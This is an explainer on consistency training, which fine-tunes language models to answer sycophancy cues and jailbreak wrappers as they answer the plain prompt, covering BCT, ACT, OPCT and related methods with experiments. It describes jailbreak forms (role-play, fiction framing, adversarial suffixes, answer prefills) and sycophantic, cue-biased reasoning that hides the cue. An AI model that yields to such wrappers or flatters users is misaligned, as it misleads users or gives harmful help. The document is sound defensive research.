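# Consistency training: teaching language models to answer a pressured prompt as they answer the plain one

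## How added context sways a model, and what consistency training aims at

Consistency training fine-tunes a language model to behave the same on two versions of a request, one plain and one with extra text that shouldn't change the answer. Researchers use it mainly because chat models tend to agree with whatever the user believes, and because manipulative prompts can get them to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The published experiments, which date from 2024 to 2026, used GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open-weight models from families such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, none of which is a leading model in late 2026.

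When asked whether 2 + 2 is (A) 5 or (B) 4, a model that can add picks B. If the question is preceded by "I like answer A, but what do you think?", the model may pick A, even though the arithmetic is the same. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses training prompts built on this pattern. It also describes a more dangerous version, in which a model refuses a direct request for help with building a bomb but complies when the same request is placed inside realistic fiction. Role-play prompts, in which the model is told to answer as a character, work in much the same way.

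A clean prompt is a request on its own, and a wrapped prompt is the same request with added text, called a cue or wrapper. For multiple-choice questions, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) defines a cue more narrowly, as text that points to one option without giving valid evidence for it. A user's hunch and an earlier wrong answer in the conversation both fit that definition. Sycophancy is a shift in the model's answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly.

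Both faults reach deployed products. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users grew tired of its flattery. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) covers two years of testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which found universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request) in every system it tested. For some models, though, the experts needed more and more time to find them.

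One user holds a mistaken opinion and means no harm, while the other is trying to get round a refusal. In both cases, the model already responds correctly to the plain prompt, so nobody has to teach it the right response. It gets the sum right and turns down the bomb request when each arrives alone, but goes wrong when irrelevant text is added. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, call both faults failures of invariance, the mathematical term for a result staying the same while something else varies. In a post about the DeepMind work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues suggested that alignment may sometimes be less about saying exactly the right thing than about saying the same thing across situations.

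### What happens inside the model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The model processes the cue in the same way as the question, so every later probability depends on the cue too, and nothing marks it as something to disregard.

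Supervised fine-tuning continues training an existing model on pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, adjusting the model's parameters, θ, to maximize the sum of log p(y | x) over all the pairs. Each pair enters that sum separately, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, written for the machine-learning conference ICML, that this is a large part of the problem. A sycophantic reply may seem coherent when read alone. The fault shows only when replies to two framings of the same question are compared, which ordinary fine-tuning never does.

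Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Cues bias this reasoning too. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about oil spills. Without a cue, GPT-3.5-Turbo reasoned that a spill reduces the nutrients available to plants, which supports option A. With a cue towards option B, it reasoned that the oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on net. The second argument is coherent and does not mention the cue.

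Some of the methods work on the model's internals, and for those one more piece of anatomy matters. A transformer, the architecture of all these models, passes its input through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The picture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer ℓ is

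h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward),

and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the vector that comes out of the last layer. The two added terms draw on different material. Attention reads the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, whereas the feed-forward part (often called the MLP) sees only the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. So a sentence at the top of a prompt can reach the processing of the question below it only through attention.

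Retraining every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, and several of the experiments train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. This method freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added alongside them. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which leaves 65,536 numbers to train. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reduced the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000.

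### The general objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the aim of the whole family as one loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

L = E[ d( f(x, t₁), f(x, t₂) ) ]

Here x is a request, and t₁ and t₂ are two ways of presenting it. f is a measurement of the model when it receives x in a given presentation, and d is a distance between two such measurements. E is the average over requests and pairs of presentations. Africa and Mani allow t₁ and t₂ to be almost anything, including two different ways of sampling an answer to the same prompt. In training against sycophancy and jailbreaks, t₁ leaves the request unchanged and t₂ adds the cue.

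The choice of perturbation determines which pressures the model is directly trained to resist. If every wrapped prompt in training contains a user who suggests an answer, the loss has no term for role-play, and any protection against it has to come from generalization. The choice also determines what counts as irrelevant, which isn't always obvious. In one of Africa and Mani's pairs, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped version, a user thinks it is 14, because 56 divided by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, and asks whether that's right. The correct answer is 7 in both cases, but a good reply to the second user would presumably also point out the mistake, which a reply to the clean prompt has no reason to mention. Cues are also sometimes correct, as Gupta and colleagues point out, and the formula doesn't account for that.

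Consistency training methods differ in what they match between the plain prompt and the pressured one. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method of Chua and colleagues, matches the text of the response. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches activations in the residual stream. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds variants that match attention weights or the hidden states of the MLP blocks. It also adds rate matching (RMCT), which only requires the model to choose the cued answer about equally often with and without the cue. Two responses can end in the same letter after different reasoning, so BCT penalizes differences that RMCT allows. ACT constrains the internal computation even where a difference would not have affected the answer.

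Last, d measures disagreement. For text, d is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the tokens of the target response given the wrapped prompt. For internal vectors, the ACT loss uses the squared distance, so a few large deviations raise the loss more than many small ones.

The formula has no term for truth or harm. A model that is wrong in the same way on both prompts has a loss of zero, and Africa and Mani stress that consistency is different from correctness. A model that gives the same reply to every request also has a loss of zero. Pres and colleagues propose preventing this trivial solution by keeping an ordinary training loss alongside the consistency term. BCT and ACT instead use the starting model's behavior on each clean prompt as a fixed target, and train only the behavior on the wrapped prompt towards it. A constant reply would miss most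 of these targets. However, the model's original behavior on the clean prompt becomes the standard, whether it was good or bad.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers used consistency training on classifiers before they applied it to chat models. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) wanted to train classifiers with very few labeled examples. They made altered copies of unlabeled examples, often paraphrasing text by translating it into another language and back, and applying random image-processing operations to images. They then penalized the model for predicting different things about the original and the copy, while an ordinary loss on the few labeled examples trained it to predict the correct labels. With 20 labeled film reviews, their classifier reached an error rate of 4.20%, better than the previous best model, which was trained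 on 25,000 labeled reviews. They state explicitly that the alteration must leave the correct label unchanged for the method to work.

Computer vision applied the same idea in Siamese networks, which run two inputs through one set of weights and compare the results. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained such a network, without labels, to produce similar outputs for two altered views of one image. Their method uses a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two sides as a constant during each update, so that only the other side changes. When they removed it, the network fell into the trivial solution in practice. The loss dropped straight to its minimum because the outputs had collapsed to a constant, and accuracy on the ImageNet classification test was 0.1%, which is chance level. With the stop-gradient, accuracy was 67.7%. The ACT loss also contains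 a stop-gradient.

Irpan and colleagues trace their work to both of these papers, but the method has a different purpose in alignment. Xie and colleagues used consistency to train a better classifier with unlabeled data. BCT and ACT try to protect behavior that a model already has, and Irpan and colleagues say that the training teaches no new good behavior. The changes to the input are also different. Paraphrasing a sentence or cropping a photograph doesn't favor any particular mistake, but adding "I like answer A" does, and people write jailbreaks because they work. BCT and ACT also need no labeled examples. Chua and colleagues count this as the main attraction, since nobody has to know the right answer, or judge whether a chain of reasoning is sound, to train a model to respond to two prompts in the same way. That seems right for questions too hard for the people doing the training, but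 it also means that the model's own answer to the plain prompt is the only guide to what is true.

### How researchers measure the effect

Chua and colleagues measure sycophancy and related faults by the biased reasoning rate (BRR). They pick a wrong answer, add a cue that points to it, and record how much more often the model gives that answer than it does with no cue present:

BRR = P(chosen wrong answer | wrapped prompt) − P(chosen wrong answer | clean prompt)

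The subtraction matters because models make mistakes even without a cue. Suppose a model gets 55% of four-option questions right and spreads its errors evenly, so that it picks each wrong option 15% of the time. If a cue towards one of those wrong options raises that rate to 40%, the model's BRR is 25 percentage points. If training lowers the BRR to 4 points, the BRR ratio, which is BRR after training divided by BRR before, is 4/25 = 0.16, a reduction of 84%. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and 0 would mean that the effect had gone.

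Some cues have no natural clean counterpart. When a user responds to a correct answer with "Are you sure?", Chua and colleagues count how often the model's final answer differs and take the baseline to be zero. BRR is also a net figure for one option, so it would miss a cue that could make the model switch among the other options. Han and colleagues therefore also report an invariance rate, the share of cases in which the clean and wrapped prompts get the same answer.

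In the 2025 DeepMind paper, Irpan and colleagues instead report the share of answers that avoid the wrong option the user suggested, without subtracting the clean-prompt rate. On that scale, the invented model above would go from 60% to 81% if its clean-prompt rate stayed at 15%. A second model could also start at 60% but pick the suggested option 30% of the time with no cue, so its BRR would be only 10 points. Converting between the scales requires the clean-prompt rate. Irpan and colleagues give accuracy on the unmodified questions, which come from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but readers can't tell from accuracy how often the model would have picked the suggested option anyway. The sycophancy figures of the two papers therefore can't be compared.

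The standard measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbroken harmful requests that the model fulfils. Another language model grades the replies. Irpan and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this, while Han and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a published grading template called StrongREJECT, so small differences in ASR between the two papers mean little.

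A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so Irpan and colleagues also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. They took 86 such requests from the test set XSTest and 105 from another, WildJailbreak, and reported the share that the model answered, so higher is better. They warn that these requests are unlike ordinary use. They also scored only whether the model refused, so a useless answer counted as much as a good one.

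## Training on the model's own answer to the clean prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning in which the model supplies its own training answers. Irpan and colleagues illustrate it with a clean prompt that asks for 2 + 2 and a wrapped prompt that first claims a math expert usually answers 5. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Give the clean prompt to the starting model, before any training, and save its answer y, here "4".
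2. Add a cue to the prompt, here the sentence about the expert.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce y when it receives the wrapped prompt.
4. Mix ordinary instructions and answers into the training data, so that the model goes on following instructions.

The last step comes from the original recipe of Chua and colleagues.

### The loss

For a single pair, the loss in the notation of Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, is in essence

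L(θ) = −log p_θ(y | wrapped prompt), where y comes from p_θ₀( · | clean prompt).

θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ for the weights in training. Suppose the sentence about the expert has pushed the probability of "4" down to 0.2. The loss is then −log 0.2, or 1.61 with natural logarithms. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

For a longer answer, the loss sums −log p over the tokens of y, with each token's probability conditioned on the wrapped prompt and the earlier tokens of y. Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are easy to predict from the earlier ones, with or without a cue. For example, if 195 tokens of a 200-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and the cue has lowered the other five to 0.2, the 195 contribute about 2 to the loss and the five about 8. So although BCT trains on the whole response, most of the loss comes from the few tokens where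 the cue would have changed the reasoning.

The temperature at which the starting model samples y also matters. Chua and colleagues used temperature 1, so the model drew each token according to its own probabilities. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on a clean prompt, the training answers will have roughly the same split. The average loss is then lowest, at 0.61, when the model also splits 70/30 on the wrapped prompt. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so every training answer would be A. Training would then push the model towards always answering A on the wrapped prompt, even though A has only a 70% probability on the clean one.

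Han and colleagues used temperature 0 for the BCT runs in their sycophancy comparison. For two of their three models, they generated one answer to each of 4,998 questions and reused it for every wrapped version of that question, which gave 14,222 pairs. Africa and Mani's version of BCT compares the full set of next-token probabilities on the two prompts, at the positions where the texts overlap, instead of sampling answers. This preserves the model's uncertainty without the noise of individual samples.

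### The original recipe

Chua and colleagues built 10,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo from the reasoning and science questions in BIG-Bench Hard, OpenBookQA and ARC. Half of the training responses contained a chain of thought, and half gave only the answer. In the wrapped prompts, a user says which option they think is right and asks for the model's view. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of this cue, and its position in the prompt varied. The paraphrases affected how well the training transferred to other kinds of pressure.

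They then added 10,000 ordinary instruction-following samples, with instructions from a public collection called Cleaned Alpaca. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers itself, so the training targets were again the model's own writing. On MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following scored out of 10, the model scored 8.35 before training and 8.41 after. A version trained without the instruction data scored about 8.3, so the extra samples made little difference on this measure.

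The exact proportions do not seem critical. With only 2,000 BCT pairs among 100,000 training examples, Chua and colleagues got nearly the same reduction in biased reasoning on cues the model had not trained on. Imran and colleagues repeated the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B, with 2,048 pairs and as many instruction samples. In their tuning runs, BCT needed at least 2,000 pairs to make a significant difference, which is a small number for a method that needs no human annotators.

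Further training on a model's own outputs might change its behavior even if the prompts contained no cues. To separate that effect from the effect of BCT, Chua and colleagues trained a control model on clean prompts with the same kind of self-generated answers, using the same total number of tokens as in BCT.

### Why the cue points to a random option

Chua and colleagues randomly chose which option the user suggests in each training prompt, so the user is sometimes right. They wanted the model's reasoning to be uncorrelated with the suggestion, not opposed to it.

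On four-option questions, a random suggestion matches the training answer in 25% of pairs, however accurate the model is. The suggestion gives no information about the training answer, so the model does best to ignore it. If the suggestion is always wrong, and the model answers 80% of the clean questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly, the suggestion matches the training answer in fewer than 7% of pairs. The model could then lower its loss by avoiding whatever the user suggests, and it might abandon a correct answer because the user suggested it.

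Irpan and colleagues trained and tested models on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong option. A model that had only learned to avoid the user's choice would do well on this test. Their other measure, accuracy on unmodified questions, wouldn't detect this habit either, because those questions contain no suggestion.

Choosing the option at random also avoids the need for an answer key, which is necessary for deliberately naming a wrong option. A small exception in Chua and colleagues' data is one variant of the cue in which the user says that the correct option is not the answer.

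### Why the model's mistakes stay in

Nobody checks the training answers for correctness either. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the clean training questions ranged from 52% for direct answers on BIG-Bench Hard to 92% on the easier part of ARC. Chua and colleagues therefore trained on direct answers to BIG-Bench Hard that were wrong nearly half the time.

BCT trains the model on its own clean-prompt answer even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is A, the model picks C on the clean prompt, and the user suggests B. The model is then trained to keep answering C, which is still wrong, but the user's suggestion did not cause the error. Removing such pairs would require correct labels, which the method is meant to do without. It would also exclude the questions the model is least able to answer, which are presumably those where a user's opinion sways it most easily. Irpan and colleagues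 note that an earlier method, which fine-tuned models on synthetic data with known correct answers, does not enforce consistency on questions a model gets wrong.

Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on its own errors did little visible harm. Across four sets of questions not in the training data, its accuracy on clean prompts was 62.9% before training and 61.5% after BCT. The control model scored 61.1%, so the small drop probably came from the additional fine-tuning, not the cues.

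The form of the answers needs checking. When Han and colleagues generated targets with GPT OSS 20B, some responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and the software saved them without a separate reasoning part. Fine-tuning on these responses taught the model to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed. Han and colleagues removed these examples, which reduced the model's training set from 14,222 pairs to 12,266.

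### Filtering the jailbreak pairs

When BCT is used against jailbreaks, keeping every clean answer as a training target would be dangerous. If the model helps with a harmful request when asked plainly, BCT would also train it to help when the same request comes in a jailbreak prompt.

Irpan and colleagues built their training pairs from harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test collection, making several jailbroken versions of each request. Some versions asked the model to play a role, some added adversarial text before or after the request, and some hid the request in a long list of harmless ones. They ran the starting model on the clean and jailbroken prompts and kept a pair only if the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the jailbroken one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the starting model refused. They trained for one pass over the data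 and updated only the attention weights to save memory.

The second condition removes pairs on which the jailbreak failed, since the model already behaves consistently there. Together, the two conditions adapt the training set to the model's own weaknesses. They also require someone to define refusal and compliance, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that these human-designed filters make the method largely, but not completely, unsupervised.

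Every target that passes the filter is a refusal. Developers usually balance such data with harmless requests that look harmful. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation, and some of their models then refused too often.

### Stale answers

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons to generate new answers for each model, even though reusing a good existing set would save computing time. Specification staleness occurs when a developer changes the guidelines on what a model should refuse or what tone it should take, because training on the old answers still teaches the old policy. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the answers, because training on them can make a better model worse.

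Irpan and colleagues argue that BCT solves the first problem by design, but they did not test this. If a developer has made the model more straightforward on clean prompts, newly generated targets will be more straightforward too. The jailbreak filter also adjusts, because it requires that the model refuse the clean prompt. Once the model starts to answer a kind of request that the new guidelines allow, those pairs drop out. However, other training has to change the clean behavior first, and developers have to regenerate the targets and repeat the fine-tuning after each change. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT to simplify training pipelines, but their evidence comes from research experiments, and they do not report using it in a released model.

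They did test capability staleness. In the sycophancy experiments, they compared BCT with fine-tuning on the answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues. Accuracy on the unmodified MMLU exam, in percent, came out as follows:

| Model | Before training | After training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers | After training on its own answers (BCT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
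| Gemma 2 27B | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 24 points when trained on the old answers and about one when trained on its own. That is strong evidence against this particular reuse of data, but the Gemma results make the explanation less clear. Three of the four Gemma models changed by less than two points. The fourth, Gemma 2 2B, lost eight, although GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably the better model. Chua and colleagues measured GPT-3.5-Turbo at about 68% on a small sample of MMLU questions, with a different prompt. The quality of the answers therefore can't be the whole reason. Imitating an unfamiliar style may also hurt a model, and Irpan and colleagues leave open whether staleness is a matter of benchmark performance, style or something else.

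Training on the old answers also seemed to make Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong suggestion fell from 86.0% to 81.4%, while BCT raised it to 89.2%. Part of the fall may only reflect the lower accuracy. A model that gets a third of the questions wrong and spreads its errors evenly will pick any given wrong option about 11% of the time without a cue, compared with about 3% for the original model. The measure does not subtract this baseline, so the old answers may have reduced the cue's influence while damaging the model in general.

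In the jailbreak experiments, the stale answers were only one model generation old. Gemma 2 wrote them for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results went in both directions:

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded, stale / fresh (%) | Harmless requests answered, stale / fresh (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 / 33.7 | 81.9 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.1 / 11.0 | 69.9 / 89.4 |
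| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2 / 2.9 | 87.5 / 73.1 |

The first column comes from ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the second from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Training on older answers made the Gemma models stricter and Gemini more permissive than training on fresh ones did. This looks more like a different balance between caution and helpfulness than a loss of ability. Gemma 2 answered only 70 to 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while Gemma 3 answered 90 to 93%, so Gemma 2's refusals may have passed on some of its caution.

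All three models had lower MMLU accuracy with stale answers, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and the confidence intervals overlap for Gemma 3 4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues call their evidence on capability staleness mixed, and suggest that the previous generation of models may have been too recent for its answers to cause harm. If a developer already has good answers from a recent predecessor, capability is a weak reason to generate new ones. The argument based on changing guidelines does not depend on these results.

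### DPO and recontextualization

BCT doesn't use the bad answer that the model gives when the cue succeeds, but direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on comparisons, does. Irpan and colleagues used DPO to make the model more likely to respond to the wrapped prompt with its answer to the clean prompt (the preferred response), relative to its answer to the wrapped prompt (the rejected response). They regard this as a variant of BCT that also pushes the model away from its current bad behavior.

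The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the good and bad answers, so it can fall when the bad answer becomes less likely, even if the good one becomes no more likely. In BCT, the loss falls only if the model becomes more likely to give the clean answer. This may partly explain why DPO was less predictable. On sycophancy, DPO was the best method for Gemma 2 2B and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On jailbreaks, it often protected at least as well as BCT, but models trained with it tended to refuse more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues also tried negative preference optimization, which uses only the bad answers and lowers their probability. They could not get it to work well, even after much tuning, and dropped it.

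They also place BCT within a broader technique, which Azarbal and colleagues named recontextualization in 2025. The model generates responses to a prompt that encourages good behavior, then trains on them as if it had produced them for a prompt that encourages bad behavior. In BCT, the first prompt is the request without the cue, but a developer could also generate the targets with added instructions to be honest or careful.

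### Newer kinds of target

Because BCT uses fixed targets, the model predicts each token of a clean answer after the earlier tokens of that same answer. It never trains on continuing from reasoning that the cue has already affected, which it may have to do in use. For future work, Irpan and colleagues propose starting the clean answer at a random point inside the bad one, so that the model also learns to change course partway through.

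The on-policy consistency training (OPCT) of Han and colleagues closes the gap differently. The model in training answers the wrapped prompt itself, and a frozen copy of the starting model, which sees only the clean prompt, scores every token of that answer. The score for the token at position t is

δ_t = log p_θ(y_t | earlier tokens, wrapped prompt) − log p_θ₀(y_t | earlier tokens, clean prompt),

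and training tries to reduce it. Suppose that a user insists on C, and the model gives C a probability of 0.8 where the frozen copy gives 0.1. The score is log 8, about 2.1, and training makes C less likely. If the model instead writes D, to which it gave 0.2 and the frozen copy 0.8, the score is about −1.4, and D becomes more likely. No target answers exist in advance, so they can't go stale while the model changes.

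Han and colleagues report that OPCT worked better than BCT against sycophancy and did less damage to other abilities. After sycophancy training with BCT, GPT OSS 20B lost between 15 and 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while with OPCT it stayed within about seven points of where it started. BCT did far less damage when Chua and colleagues used it on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the difference may come from the training data, because Han and colleagues describe training on the pairs alone, without the instruction data that made up half of the original mixture. Their jailbreak version of BCT also made five to nine passes over 100 harmful requests, while Irpan and colleagues made one pass over a larger set. OPCT was slower and more expensive than BCT. Training three models against sycophancy took about 48 hours and $50 of rented computing with OPCT, compared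 with about 2.5 hours and $9 with BCT.

The same procedure works when the frozen copy sees more text than the model in training. In one experiment, a user asks for a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. Only the frozen copy's prompt contains the guideline that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the model in training learns to warn of the danger without seeing the guideline. OPCT outperformed fine-tuning on fixed answers on two of the three models in this experiment and matched it on the third.

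Rate matching, the method of Imran and colleagues, uses no target text. If a model picks the cued option 5% of the time on a clean prompt and 40% of the time on the wrapped one, the target is 5%, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that bring the wrapped-prompt rate closer to it. Imran and colleagues needed only 64 questions for a significant effect, but they sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all. Under this reward, the model can still mention the cue in its reasoning.

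## Matching internal activations instead of words

Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model so that its internal activations on a wrapped prompt resemble those on the clean one. It does not use the model's answers. Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

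Irpan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and saved its residual-stream activations after every layer. Then they ran the same questions with a user suggesting a wrong answer, and patched the model by overwriting the new activations with the saved ones. They stopped patching when the model began to answer. The model avoided the user's suggestion 49% of the time without patching, 65% with only layer 20 patched, and 86% with all layers patched. The researchers' explanation is that more thorough patching leaves the suggestion fewer ways to affect the answer.

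The 86% is probably close to the best possible result. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of unmodified MMLU questions right, so if its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, it picks any given one about 13% of the time with no cue. It would then score 87% if the cue had no effect.

How much this shows depends on which tokens Irpan and colleagues patched, and their descriptions differ. In the paper they mention every position in the prompt, but in their post they write that they patched only the tokens that both prompts end with. Overwriting every position is nearly the same as running the clean prompt, so a good score would be unsurprising. Patching only the shared ending would be a harder test, because the model could still attend to the cue's activations.

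Patching isn't a practical defense, because it requires a clean version of every prompt, and someone who sends a jailbreak won't supply one. ACT instead trains the model to produce activations close to the clean ones when it receives only the wrapped prompt. This only partly reproduces the effect of patching. Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's suggestion 64% of the time after ACT, compared with 86% with patching.

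### The ACT loss

For one pair of prompts, the loss is

L(θ) = average over ℓ and t of ‖ h_θ(ℓ, t | wrapped prompt) − sg[ h_θ₀(ℓ, t | clean prompt) ] ‖²

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t. As before, θ₀ denotes the starting weights and θ the weights being trained. The double bars with the exponent denote the squared distance between two vectors, and sg is the stop-gradient.

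Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers at each position (in Gemma 3 4B it holds 2,560). At one layer and position, the clean prompt gives (3, 1) and the wrapped prompt gives (5, 0). The differences are 2 and −1, so the squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. If training moves the wrapped activation halfway to the clean one, to (4, 0.5), the squared distance falls to 1.25. Halving the gap removes three quarters of the loss, so training pushes hardest where the activations differ most.

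The stop-gradient holds the clean activations constant. Without it, the model could also lower the loss by moving them towards the wrapped ones, and the cue would then influence its answers to plain questions. The clean activations in the formula above come from the starting weights, so they never change and can be computed in advance. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a version of ACT that stores them once, so each training step needs only one forward and backward pass, on the wrapped prompt.

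In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues train LoRA adapters and switch them off for the clean prompt, which restores the starting model without a second copy of the weights. Africa and Mani rerun the clean prompt at every step, apparently with the current weights. The stop-gradient matters more in their version because the target can drift as the model changes.

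ACT needs no sampled answers, so it has no training text that could go stale. But it does need access to the model's activations during training, so Irpan and colleagues expect BCT to be easier to use in production.

### Which tokens to match

When Irpan and colleagues matched activations at every token position, training led to what they call divergent behavior. They therefore restricted the loss to the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. If a user names a favorite answer and then asks for 2 + 2 with two options, this shared suffix is the question and its options. The loss skips the user's stated favorite, which the clean prompt lacks.

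Leaving out shared text before a cue makes little difference. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the text before the cue starts out with the same activations in both prompts. For the same reason, internal matching has almost nothing to train on when an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer.

Some jailbreaks add text after the request, which can shrink the shared suffix to a few closing tokens. At least one token is always shared, because every prompt ends with the same end marker. Irpan and colleagues say that restricting ACT to the shared suffix makes it less effective against these jailbreaks, although it still reduced them. ACT may still help because the model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position in the prompt, so matching activations at even that position constrains how the answer begins.

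### The loss weight and the layers

Irpan and colleagues multiplied the ACT loss by 0.0001, compared with a weight of 1 for BCT. They found that this value worked well across model sizes and that even small gradients from activations could change behavior a lot. Africa and Mani used the same factor to prevent numerical overflow, since activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more. If each of 2,560 activation values differs by 10, the squared distance is 256,000, and the weight reduces it to 25.6.

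The factor's effect differs between the two implementations because Africa and Mani average the squared differences over the numbers in the vector instead of adding them up. The same example then gives a weighted loss of only 0.01. For ACT alone, the exact value of the factor may not matter much, because Irpan and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each gradient by its recent size and so largely cancels a constant factor. The factor matters more when ACT runs alongside another loss.

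Irpan and colleagues also tested whether ACT has to change the whole network. On Gemma 2 2B, they compared updating all layers with updating only the second half. They scored each model by F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of wrong suggestions it avoided and its MMLU accuracy. The model with all layers updated avoided 64.0% of wrong suggestions and scored 58.6% on MMLU, for an F1 of 0.612. With only the second half updated, both figures were 60.0%, for an F1 of 0.600. They conclude that the circuitry behind sycophancy is not confined to the later layers.

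That conclusion rests on a small difference. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.604 to 0.620 and 0.592 to 0.608, overlap slightly, and the model with fewer updated layers kept more of its original MMLU accuracy of 61.0%. The experiment also limited which weights could change, not where the loss compared activations. The patching test, in which patching one layer did much worse than patching all of them, is more direct evidence that activations should be matched at many layers.

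### Matching the MLP blocks

In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues introduced two variants that match other parts of the network. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) works on the feed-forward blocks. Each block expands the vector at one position into a longer list of numbers, multiplies these by a gate that suppresses some of them, and compresses the result before adding it to the residual stream. MLPCT compares the long lists just before the compression. Its loss is

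L = average over ℓ and t of (1 − cos(a, b)), with cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a is the clean list and b the wrapped one. Cosine distance depends on the direction of a vector but not its length. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the loss is zero, although the squared distance is 25.

Gautam and colleagues froze the MLP weights and put adapters only on the attention weights, so training can lower the loss only by changing what attention contributes to each MLP block's input.

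They tested the design by training Gemma 3 4B for one pass over 4,000 sycophancy prompts. Before training, the model's biased reasoning rate (BRR) was 53.2 points. Each row below changes one choice from the default of cosine distance, adapters on queries and values, and all layers.

| Choice | Setting | BRR after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Cosine (default) | 7.0 |
| Distance | Smooth L1, which penalizes large differences less than squaring does | 9.4 |
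| Distance | Squared distance | 16.4 |
| Distance | Squared distance after normalizing the vectors | 35.8 |
| Adapters | Queries and values (default) | 7.0 |
| Adapters | Queries, keys and values | 6.0 |
| Adapters | Queries, keys, values and outputs | 3.6 |
| Layers compared | All (default) | 7.0 |
| Layers compared | Last half | 9.2 |
| Layers compared | Last quarter | 10.8 |

Queries and keys determine which tokens a position attends to, while values and outputs determine what it takes from them. Adapting all four roughly halved the remaining bias. Gautam and colleagues infer that the model needs full control over how information moves between tokens. But the extra adapters also add trainable parameters, which could account for some of the gain.

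The result for normalized vectors is strange because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is exactly twice their cosine distance. The best and worst losses in the table therefore measure the same thing on different scales. Gautam and colleagues argue that normalizing destroys useful information about magnitude, but cosine distance ignores overall magnitude too. The gap more likely comes from the size of the loss or some other implementation detail.

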